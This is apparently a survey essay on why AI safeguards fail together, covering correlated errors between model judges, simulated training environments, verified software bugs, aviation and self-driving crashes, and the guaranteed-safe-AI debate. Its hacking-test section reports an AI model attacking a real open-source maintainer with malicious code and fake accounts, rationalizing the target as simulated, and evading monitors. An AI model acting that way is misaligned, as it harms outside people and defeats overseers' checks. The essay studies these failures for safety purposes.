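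| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet they made errors together 7.7 times as often as expected of independent judges. Adding the five small models to six leading ones lowered the correlation from 0.44 to 0.19 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90 to 91.5 percent, though the three leading models alone were still more accurate on these pairs. On 300 pairs about safety, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best, at 71 percent compared with 68 percent for the three leading models. Hossain and colleagues also tested whether training on preferences causes the overlap in errors, but in three small models it slightly reduced the overlap, so the cause is still unknown.

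Suppose a developer grades training with one of these leading models and checks the result with another, and each is wrong 8 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64 percent of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on

0.0064 + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.048,

or 4.8 percent. The second model catches about 40 percent of the first one's errors, when an independent one would catch 92 percent. That is worth paying for, but it isn't close to a second safeguard at full strength. Training may make it worse, because an optimizer seeks out the first model's errors, including the shared ones. The measurements come from questions about text and say nothing directly about rare physical dangers.

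### Language models as simulated worlds

Developers now also use language models to simulate the environments in which agents train. The model generates the replies of, for example, a bank's or shop's software and customers, so developers don't have to build a working version. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) gives prompts for this, and for having a language model grade whether the agent understood the task and handled the replies correctly. A misconception about how the software works could then affect both the agent's practice and its grade.

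In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such simulations are. They gave seven leading models 400 problems from 167 simulated environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. Each problem contained the current data, an action and the program code that carries it out. The model had to predict both the reply the agent would see and the changes to the stored data. The correct answers came from running the code.

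All seven models predicted the stored data almost perfectly when an action changed nothing, but far less accurately when it changed something. For actions with one or two changes, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the visible reply correctly in 80 percent of cases but the resulting data in only 22 percent. For three to six changes, the figures were 76.5 and 8.5 percent. An agent could receive confirmation of a purchase that the simulated fund never recorded. The reply would not reveal the mistake, so a grader that sees only the replies would miss it too.

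The test is strict because the predicted data had to match exactly, and some of it may depend on clock readings that no model could predict. The main results come from models that answered without extended reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained a much smaller, 4-billion-parameter model that predicted the data better than all seven. Their benchmark didn't test whether agents trained on the faulty predictions behave badly.

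*LOGIGEN* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a simulator's quirks affect the behavior of agents trained in it. The agents were trained to help a simulated customer, played by a language model. When the simulator's randomness was set low, an agent earned higher rewards sooner but became less competent at the tasks. It had apparently learned phrasings that drew favorable replies from that one model. The researchers discovered the problem by testing agents with a customer played by a different model; in tests with the training simulator alone, the worse agent would have looked better. Training with more varied customers reduced the problem, as extra randomness did for the video-game agent trained in a learned copy of its game.

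Simulated customers also differ from real ones in ways that a second simulator might not reveal. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers volunteered more information, objected less when things went wrong and often rated the agent higher than people did. An agent trained with such customers gets little practice with angry or vague ones, and an evaluation that also uses simulated customers will seldom reveal that lack of practice.

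In a study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users matched speakers of African American and Indian English least well. *UserProxyBench* (2026) therefore scores the simulated user separately from the agent, but it measures whether the simulated user follows its instructions, not whether it resembles a person.

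Some developers think accuracy matters less than this suggests. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (2026) argues that an agent can learn to use a weather service from invented forecasts, because what it needs to learn is to pick the right tool, send the right city and date, and read the reply correctly. The paper cites earlier work in which agents trained on simulated web searches did about as well as agents trained on real ones, or better.

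The argument holds for skills that don't depend on what the reply says, but not when the agent has to learn what its actions cause. An invented temperature does no harm, but an agent trained in a simulator where every deleted file can be restored learns that deleting is safe. The survey *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) adds that once a simulated environment also supplies the reward or acts as the verifier, the agent has an incentive to exploit the environment's blind spots. It recommends continual correction with evidence from the real environment, as the robot researchers did with their box-moving humanoid.

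### Getting the truth from a model that knows more

If the supervisor is wrong but the supervised system has the right answer, developers could try to extract that answer. The thought experiment about the vault explains why this may be hard. Weak-to-strong training is a simple way to test whether this works. A stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, including the mistaken ones. If the stronger model gives right answers where its supervisor was wrong, the training has drawn out knowledge that the supervisor lacked.

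Goel and colleagues ran this test on 15 language tasks with 12 pairs of models, each with a supervisor of 1 to 3 billion parameters and a student of 7 to 9 billion. To find out which questions each student could learn to answer, they trained a copy of it on the true answers. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong and this copy got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels answered 71.9 percent correctly.

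On the other 28 percent, the student could have answered correctly but still failed as its supervisor did. The students were right on 75 percent of all the questions before this training, so part of the 71.9 percent may be knowledge they kept despite the supervisor's labels, rather than knowledge that the training brought out.

Training on the weak labels raised the students' overall accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, compared with 11.2 points for training on the true answers. The students gained most where they and their supervisors made different mistakes. They correctly answered 42.2 percent of the questions that the supervisor got right and the copy trained on true answers got wrong. So overlap between models' errors reduces what a model can learn from an imperfect supervisor, just as it makes a second judge less useful.

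The models in these experiments were small, and the mistakes they had to overcome were ordinary. In the vault, a planner searches for exactly the cases that fool the supervisor, so a success rate measured on typical questions may not hold there. A verifier that relied on such answers to rule out every catastrophe would also need a success rate far above 72 percent.

Another approach uses a probe, a small classifier trained to detect flawed answers from a network's internal activity. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that had scored 99.3 percent, on a scale where guessing gives 50, at recognizing flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On their own models after RLHF, it did little better than guessing. The defects that Chandna and colleagues found may explain this. If a model never received the end of a problem, its internal activity may contain no sign that its answer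 is wrong.

Researchers can tell ignorance from concealment only when they can show independently that the model has the knowledge. Goel and colleagues did this with the copies trained on true answers. That method requires people who know the true answers, so it can measure success only on questions where somebody could have corrected the supervisor.

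## Failures of verified and certified systems in use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers had planted the mistake or knew the right answers. Engineers whose system is already in use don't have that advantage, so they learn that an assumption was false when a server crashes, someone gets hurt, or an auditor checks it.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers exchange messages and have to stay consistent even if some of them fail. The study found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give clients wrong answers.

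Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the operating system. Three were in the specifications and two in the tools that run the verification. For example, real networks sometimes deliver the same packet twice, and in Chapar a duplicate packet could break the consistency that the proof was meant to guarantee. IronFleet's build tool could report a successful verification when the program searching for the proof had crashed.

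Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, warned other safety engineers that the count alone might mislead them. He also quoted the audit as saying that Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the verified protocols themselves in more than eight months of work, which included a targeted search for such errors.

The world model behind such a proof is a description of the network, the disk and the operating system. Most of the bugs arose where that description was wrong. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT lecture notes on the audit, adds that a specification can also guarantee too little or too much. None of the systems involved training, so the audit shows failures of verification alone. Testing remained a good, separate safeguard. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests the boundary between verified and unverified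 parts, and it automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

A proof protects even less when it covers only the design. Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data in agreement, has a formal specification, but the software testing company Antithesis reports bugs in several implementations of it. Programmers wrote the running code by hand, so its correctness depended on their own assumptions.

### Code that AI wrote and proved

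AI has made proofs about software much easier to produce. Many of the new proofs are written in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. For example, AI agents proved the correctness of lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, according to *Formally Verified Code* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026).

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. According to the results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but the fuzzing found two bugs outside the part that the proofs cover. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, and it was in code for which nobody had written a specification. The other was in the runtime, the supporting code beneath every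 Lean program. It was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

The runtime bug matters more for the independence of safeguards, because two programs with separate authors and separate proofs can both be exposed to it. Both proofs assume the runtime works. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes how engineers on one project at Amazon Web Services chose what to trust. The project's privacy software has more than 12,000 lines of proof. The engineers use a custom-built translator instead of Lean's compiler, so the compiler can't introduce errors into the finished program, but they have to trust the translator.

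The proof checker can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 accepting a few lines of nonsense as a proof of the theorem, which takes millions of lines to prove properly. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. If a developer rewards an AI system for proofs that Lean accepts and also uses Lean for the final check, a bug like this could undermine both training and verification. Running each proof through a second checker with different code would make the final check less dependent on Lean.

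More often, the proof is valid but proves the wrong statement. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) describes AI systems that rewrite a problem into something easier to prove without showing that the two versions are equivalent, and sometimes they aren't. When the same system writes both the specification and the proof, a person still has to read the specification.

### A helicopter that attackers could not take over

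Some proofs have also held. From 2012 to 2017, the US military's research agency DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which rebuilt the software of vehicles so that attackers could not take control of them. The vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), who helped run the program, describe the results in *The HACMS program*.

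The engineers divided each vehicle's software into compartments. An operating system core, or kernel, called seL4 kept the compartments apart, and a machine-checked proof showed that its code did so. New programming languages ruled out common memory errors in the flight software. DARPA then hired professional attackers, gave them the source code and let them start inside the compartment that ran the camera. They could crash that compartment but could not break out of it or disturb the flight controls.

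This guarantee concerned only what one piece of software could do to another, so the proof did not have to model physical objects and needed to assume little beyond a correctly working processor. It therefore could not rule out physical accidents, such as the helicopter flying into a power line. The hired attackers also searched for false assumptions, an outside check that most proofs lack. Even so, the assumptions about the processor had gaps. The seL4 proofs do not cover information that leaks through timing, and in 2018 researchers published the Spectre attacks, which use timing to read data that a processor is supposed to keep private.

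### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Passenger aircraft rely on certification rather than proof. The manufacturer analyzes what could go wrong, tests part of the analysis and submits it to a regulator. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and exposed a flawed assumption in all three steps.

The aircraft had a new function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave wrong readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

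In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that Boeing had considered unintended activation of MCAS and rated the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would recognize the problem immediately and correct it. It checked this with pilots in a simulator, where engineers moved the tail surface as MCAS would but did not simulate the faulty sensor. A faulty sensor also makes the control column shake and sets off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots on the two flights faced several confusing problems instead of the single clear one tested in the simulator.

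The assumption about how pilots behave also affected the design. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the first crash that, because of this assumption, relying on a single sensor seemed acceptable and met the certification requirements. The choice of a single sensor, the hazard rating, the simulator tests and the regulator's approval therefore all depended on the same assumption. This was a common-cause failure of four safeguards, though none of them was a proof or a trained policy.

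There was already evidence that pilots could take longer to respond than the roughly four seconds that federal guidance let manufacturers assume. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. In its final design, MCAS moved the tail surface 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A pilot who reacted in four seconds would have had to undo about 1.1 degrees of movement, while one who took ten would have had to undo the full 2.5.

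Some pilots did behave as Boeing expected. The day before the first crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that moves the tail surface and landed safely. Boeing's assumption was true of some crews, but Boeing used it to support a property that had to hold for every crew.

### Two self-driving cars

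In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at about 44 mph. The software labeled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, changing the label several times. It predicted an object's path partly from its label, and it discarded her earlier movements each time the label changed. It never labeled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The error was in the software's ontology, which had no category that both fit her and predicted a path across the road.

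At 44 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 28 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to stop. It then waited another second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent sudden braking at false alarms. Uber assumed that the human operator would take over in a real emergency, but the operator was looking at a phone.

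The missing category caused both the prediction of her path and the decision to brake to fail. The operator failed for a different reason. The remaining safeguard was Volvo's built-in emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. A manufacturer's simulations of its own product deserve some caution, but these suggest that a safeguard built by other people, on other assumptions, would probably have saved her life. Uber later left Volvo's system on while its own software drove.

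A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 involved the fallback itself. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then did further harm by moving again.

Cruise's software was designed to either keep the car still after a collision or pull it over to clear the road, depending on how it classified the collision. An investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent (2024) found that the software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

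Like a safety filter's fallback policy, the maneuver was meant to reduce risk after something had gone wrong. But it relied on the same perception software as ordinary driving, so one error caused the car both to misjudge the collision and to respond harmfully. In a formal recall of 950 cars, Cruise changed the software so that they would stay still in such cases. A fallback that depends on less information about the situation is less exposed to this kind of error, though stopping can be more dangerous than driving on, for example at a railway crossing.

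### A hacking test that reached real people

An AI agent can also be mistaken about its surroundings. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyberattack safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model exceeded the intended limits of the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

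In the worst run, the exercise's intended methods had failed. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted a public website for software projects. It wrongly concluded that an unrelated project there was part of the exercise, submitted malicious code to the project, and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused twice, and the run ended when time ran out. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the attack caused no real-world harm.

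Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI did not yet know how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test. A false belief that its targets were simulated seemed a natural explanation, because the model had called them "personas".

Working for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the explanation by replaying the run in a simulation with no internet access. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They also added as many as 16 notes stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. They let the model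 continue the task in some replays and asked it about the target in others.

With about four notes, the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it continued the attack in every replay with all 16 notes. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

If the false belief had caused the attacks, correcting it should have reduced their number. The correction changed the model's answers but not its actions. The model usually stopped when the summary included the order to stop, which shows that it could act on what the summary contained, but it largely ignored information about who would get hurt.

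A model's answer to a direct question may not reveal what guides it during a task. As the replays went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for that conclusion. The most common was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument favored the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead, and less capable models from Anthropic gave fewer of them.

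The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suggest that training may have favored reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task, though they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as indirect. If they are right, the false belief comes partly from the drive to finish, and better information about the setting would do little good because the model would explain it away.

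Anthropic's replays suggest that telling the model real people are involved has more effect before an attack than during it. Infobae reports that the model began the attack in 83 percent of replays, but in only 13 percent when its notes warned beforehand that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. A mistaken view of the setting therefore probably helped to start the attack but explains little of why it continued. In AISI's replays, the model already had a plan when it received the notes.

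More than one model has shown this behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
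| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so its clean record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. But the newer Anthropic models may not behave as well in ordinary use, because they suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its figure hard to interpret.

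Four other incidents fit the shared-cause argument better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models gaining access to real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error meant that they did have access. The testers were relying on the lack of access to contain the models, and the models had been given it as a reason to think that their targets were not real. The false statement that there was no internet access therefore weakened both the containment and whatever restraint the models had learned.

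A model's mistaken view of its situation can also mislead a monitor that reads the model's account. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed one of these incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. For the July test, by contrast, Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behavior at once, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but that nobody was monitoring the tests in any of them.

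### How often such failures happen

These cases don't show how often an agent would break its limits in a company's network. Mythos 5 broke the limits in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, but the exercise was hard, and the model had internet access and lacked its usual safeguards. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, it found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, but in most of them the model had no opportunity to attack anyone.

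After its crash, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles by then, so the estimate implies that Cruise should have expected 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions. One crash is too little evidence to confirm or refute the estimate.

Verified software that works attracts no investigation. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys verified systems in use and reports considerable disagreement about whether verification is practical beyond a few expensive, life-critical projects. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems but did not audit unverified ones in the same way, so there is no baseline for judging whether that number is high.

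Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, allow a fairer comparison. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran randomly generated programs through a range of compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. One compiler, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof for most of its translation steps. They spent six years of computing time testing it and found no wrong translations in the verified part, although an early version had bugs in the unverified parts.

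These cases don't offer the same comparison between learned and programmed systems. MCAS followed rules that engineers had written, Mythos 5 learned its behavior, and the two self-driving cars combined learned perception with written rules. They did different jobs under different conditions, and investigators chose them because something had gone wrong. To find out whether learned controllers fail more often when the world differs from the model, researchers would have to give both kinds of system the same task and the same false assumption, then count the failures of each.

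## The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Critics and defenders of guaranteed safe AI agree that a proof is only as reliable as the world model it depends on, but they disagree about whether anyone can build a good enough model of the settings where AI could do the most harm.

### Moving the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a software-testing library used by about a million developers, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that before he could accept a proof, someone would have to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He therefore thinks the framework has moved the problem without solving it. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modeling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. He likes formal verification and thinks it belongs in a portfolio of methods.

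Dalrymple and colleagues reply that this objection applies to every way of making AI safe, because each relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Road tests of a self-driving car, for example, assume that other drivers will keep behaving as they did during the tests. But people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them, and a clean record over a million miles would then be weak evidence that the cars are safe.

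Proponents of guaranteed safe AI are right about tests, and writing assumptions down helps. A regulator who reads that the cart brakes at 4 m/s² can ask whether that holds on wet floors. But engineers can't write down an assumption they haven't noticed. The cart's engineers never decided to assume that the warehouse had no glass doors, because their model has no category for them. Threat modeling can miss the door too, but someone who walks around the building with a list of possible accidents is more likely to notice it than someone who checks equations.

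Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges as an example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. This is good evidence that better models can make structures much safer. But engineers improved their models partly by studying collapses, and nobody can learn from a catastrophe that ends in extinction.

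Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model contains billions of numbers, far too many for verification tools to reason about. This objection is weaker because guaranteed safe AI doesn't require a proof about the whole network. The verifier can check each output, such as a proposed plan, before anything acts on it, and the plan may be far simpler than the network that produced it.

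### Missing rules and missing measurements

Some critics doubt that people could write an adequate model. A proof needs a complete set of rules to reason from, and biologists, unlike programmers, don't have one. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but only to show that bugs in the code would not make it fail, not to prove that the rover would land safely. If software caused a fifth of failed landings, a perfect proof about the software would leave four-fifths of the risk.

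Dalrymple and colleagues answer that although physics is unfinished, its best theories appear to be completely accurate in certain domains, including the one where today's AI systems operate. A proof could rest on those theories if it also required the system to stay within that domain. The domain is large, since physicists have tested the theory of particles at energies at least ten billion times that of a chemical bond.

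But knowing the laws of physics doesn't give engineers a usable model. Nobody can calculate from particle physics how a tire grips a soapy floor, so engineers measure it, perhaps on a different floor. The laws also don't determine whether there is soap on the floor. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics could not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They suggest inferring such facts from data, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. Their suggestion is sensible, but it makes the proof depend on data that the developers may also use for training.

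The two sides disagree most about machines that synthesize DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's coauthors, had proposed requiring such machines to verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues list a narrower goal among the easier tasks, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Other defenders suggest an intermediate test that rejects any sequence whose proteins could help a virus enter a human cell.

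| What the proof rules out | What the world model has to cover | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences on a list | The machine itself | Any new pathogen |
| Sequences that could help a virus enter a cell | How viral proteins interact with the surfaces of human cells | Toxins that act without entering cells |
| Anything harmful to people | Human biology as a whole | Nothing, if the model is right |

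The test for cell entry is a sound over-approximation of one danger, since a virus that can't enter cells can't infect anyone, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Both sides can be right, because a proof about a list needs almost no biology, while the thousand-year estimate is for the last row.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that sufficiently accurate models are possible. In the scenarios that worry people most, an AI system reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough to plan in.

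This argument leaves out how much less an attacker needs to know than a defender, who must rule out every weakness rather than find one. An AI system could predict the results of its own plan very well without a model that covers all the harmful outcomes a verifier must exclude. Even if it had such a model, its engineers might be unable to translate the model's concepts into their own.

### Monitors, backups and short horizons

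Defenders of guaranteed safe AI supplement the world model with a runtime monitor and a backup system, and critics have asked why a guaranteed system would need either. This is a reasonable complaint about the word "guaranteed", but it is a little unfair, since the guarantee always depended on the model being accurate and the monitor checks whether it is.

As Dalrymple and colleagues note, a self-driving car can't just switch off at speed, so its backup controller has to bring it to a safe state. In a design called black-box simplex, the main controller only has to keep the system in states from which the backup could still bring it to safety, so the verifier needs to check only a few steps ahead. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

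Short horizons help with errors that build up over time, such as a slow drift in the cart's estimate of its position, but not with errors that are present from the first step. The cart's verifier would use the figure of 4 m/s² to calculate whether the backup could still stop in time, and on the wet floor it would get the wrong answer however often it repeated the calculation. Renewing the approval every hour would help only if someone used what happened during that hour to correct the model.

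### A sound model of people

Human behavior is the hardest case for both sides. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI need a world model that allows for everything people might do and still lets the AI system do something useful. Critics who say no such model exists have to account for the cases where there is one.

One such case is physical safety around a slow machine. Suppose the cart's model contains no psychology and allows a person to run at up to 3 m/s in any direction. From 2 m/s on a dry floor, the cart needs 0.55 seconds and 0.6 m to stop, and the person can cover 1.65 m in that time. The cart must therefore start braking while the person is at least 2.25 m away if it is to stop before they meet. If the floor may be wet, stopping takes 2.05 seconds and the distance grows to 8.25 m, which would stop work in a busy warehouse. At 0.5 m/s, the cart is still useful and needs only 1.8 m even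 on a wet floor.

Defenders often name electricity grids as another suitable case, because the choices of many households average out. Suppose an AI system sets prices for 10,000 homes, each of which draws 10 kW a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise. If households act independently, total demand averages 20 MW with a standard deviation of 0.4 MW. Demand would almost never exceed 22.4 MW, which is six standard deviations above the average, so a verifier that assumes independence would approve a network built for 25 MW. But suppose every household has set its car to charge when the price drops. When the system cuts the price at midnight, all the homes draw power at once and demand jumps to 100 MW. The verifier's assumption fails because the system's own price cut coordinated the households.

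A sound model would include the possibility that all the homes switch on together, so the network would have to withstand five times its average load. Engineers could instead limit how many homes get a price cut at the same moment, which a verifier can easily check, but they would have to think of that limit first. Training would not teach the system to stagger its price cuts either if the simulator treated households as independent, because a midnight discount for everyone would then be a cheap way to use spare power. The proof and the training would both fail because they wrongly assumed that households act independently.

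Conversation is harder still, because a person might do almost anything after reading messages from a persuasive AI system, including switching off its safeguards. A sound world model would have to allow for every such reaction, so the verifier would block every message. If the engineers exclude some reactions, the proof depends on assumptions about what people can't be persuaded to do. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a robust specification to prevent a chatbot from giving harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, and some defenders of the approach consider open-ended chat outside its scope.

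One proposal avoids having to model people's minds by limiting how much the system can choose to tell them. The verifier accepts an answer only if it comes with a proof that it is the only correct one. The system can then choose only whether to answer, which gives it one bit of influence per question. Over 20 questions, it could send at most 20 bits, enough to pick one of about a million messages.

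However, few useful outputs are unique. If a bridge design has 100 details with two acceptable options each, the system can hide 100 bits of information in it. Engineers could make the answer unique by asking for the cheapest design and breaking ties by a fixed rule, but someone would have to prove that no cheaper design exists. The system's response time can also carry information. The proposal also assumes that a few dozen bits chosen by a hostile intelligence are harmless, which is again a claim about human psychology.

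Sound models of people therefore seem feasible where a fuse or a top speed limits what people can do, but not where the danger lies in what they come to believe. Critics complain that advocates call for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when arguing that the approach matters, but turn to well-understood, closed domains when arguing that it is feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues are open to this complaint because their examples range from translating computer code, where the world model describes a program's inputs and what an attacker can do, to stabilizing the Earth's climate.

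### A claimed proof of impossibility

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that nobody can ever build a verifiably safe general AI system. The paper treats an AI system as a computer program, and safety as a property of the program's outputs for each input. It assumes that a general AI can run any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. A universal verifier would have to decide, for every possible program, whether it is safe.

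Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out a verifier that can decide whether any given program is safe. For any program A, one can build a program B that first runs A and then, if A finishes, behaves safely. If a program that never responds counts as unsafe, B is safe exactly when A finishes. The verifier could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

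The theorem is correct, but guaranteed safe AI only needs a verifier that never passes an unsafe system, not a universal one. This verifier may reject any number of safe systems that lack a proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can in principle check one fixed, finite system, though the check may take impossibly long. Gumbau Mezquita also discusses requiring a system to prove each action safe before taking it, which would block some harmless actions whose proofs are too complex.

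The paper's claim about systems that rewrite themselves is more original. The paper proves that, for certain update rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next update will change its safety status. It concludes from this that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because an algorithm that fails on some programs can still succeed on the one that engineers have built. In one counterexample, a program is safe if it answers every question, and the update rule depends on its answer to question 0. If the answer is an even number, the new program answers every question with that number plus two. If the answer is odd, the new program answers question 0 and hangs on all the others. If there is no answer, the new program never answers anything. The theorem applies to this rule. Yet a program that starts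 by answering 0 to every question will answer 2 after the first update, then 4, then 6, so it always changes and is provably always safe.

The paper has even less bearing on wrong world models, because it doesn't model a world. The cart's controller gives the same commands on a wet floor as on a dry one, so even a perfect verifier of its inputs and outputs would reach the same verdict for both. The paper's closest result is that a verifier that observes a program on a fixed set of inputs can't detect a change in the program's behavior on other inputs, much as the scanner can't detect glass. But a proof can cover untested inputs, and the cart's proof fails because its model omits the door.

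### Guards with simpler models

In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on the engineering of dependable systems to take a position between the two sides. They think that models are essential, but that engineers can't assure the accuracy of a model built by a learned perception system, such as a self-driving car's model of the road. A conventional guard can check the car's chosen actions by simulating each one in a model. But if the guard uses the car's own model, an error in it can lead the car to choose an unsafe action and the guard to approve it.

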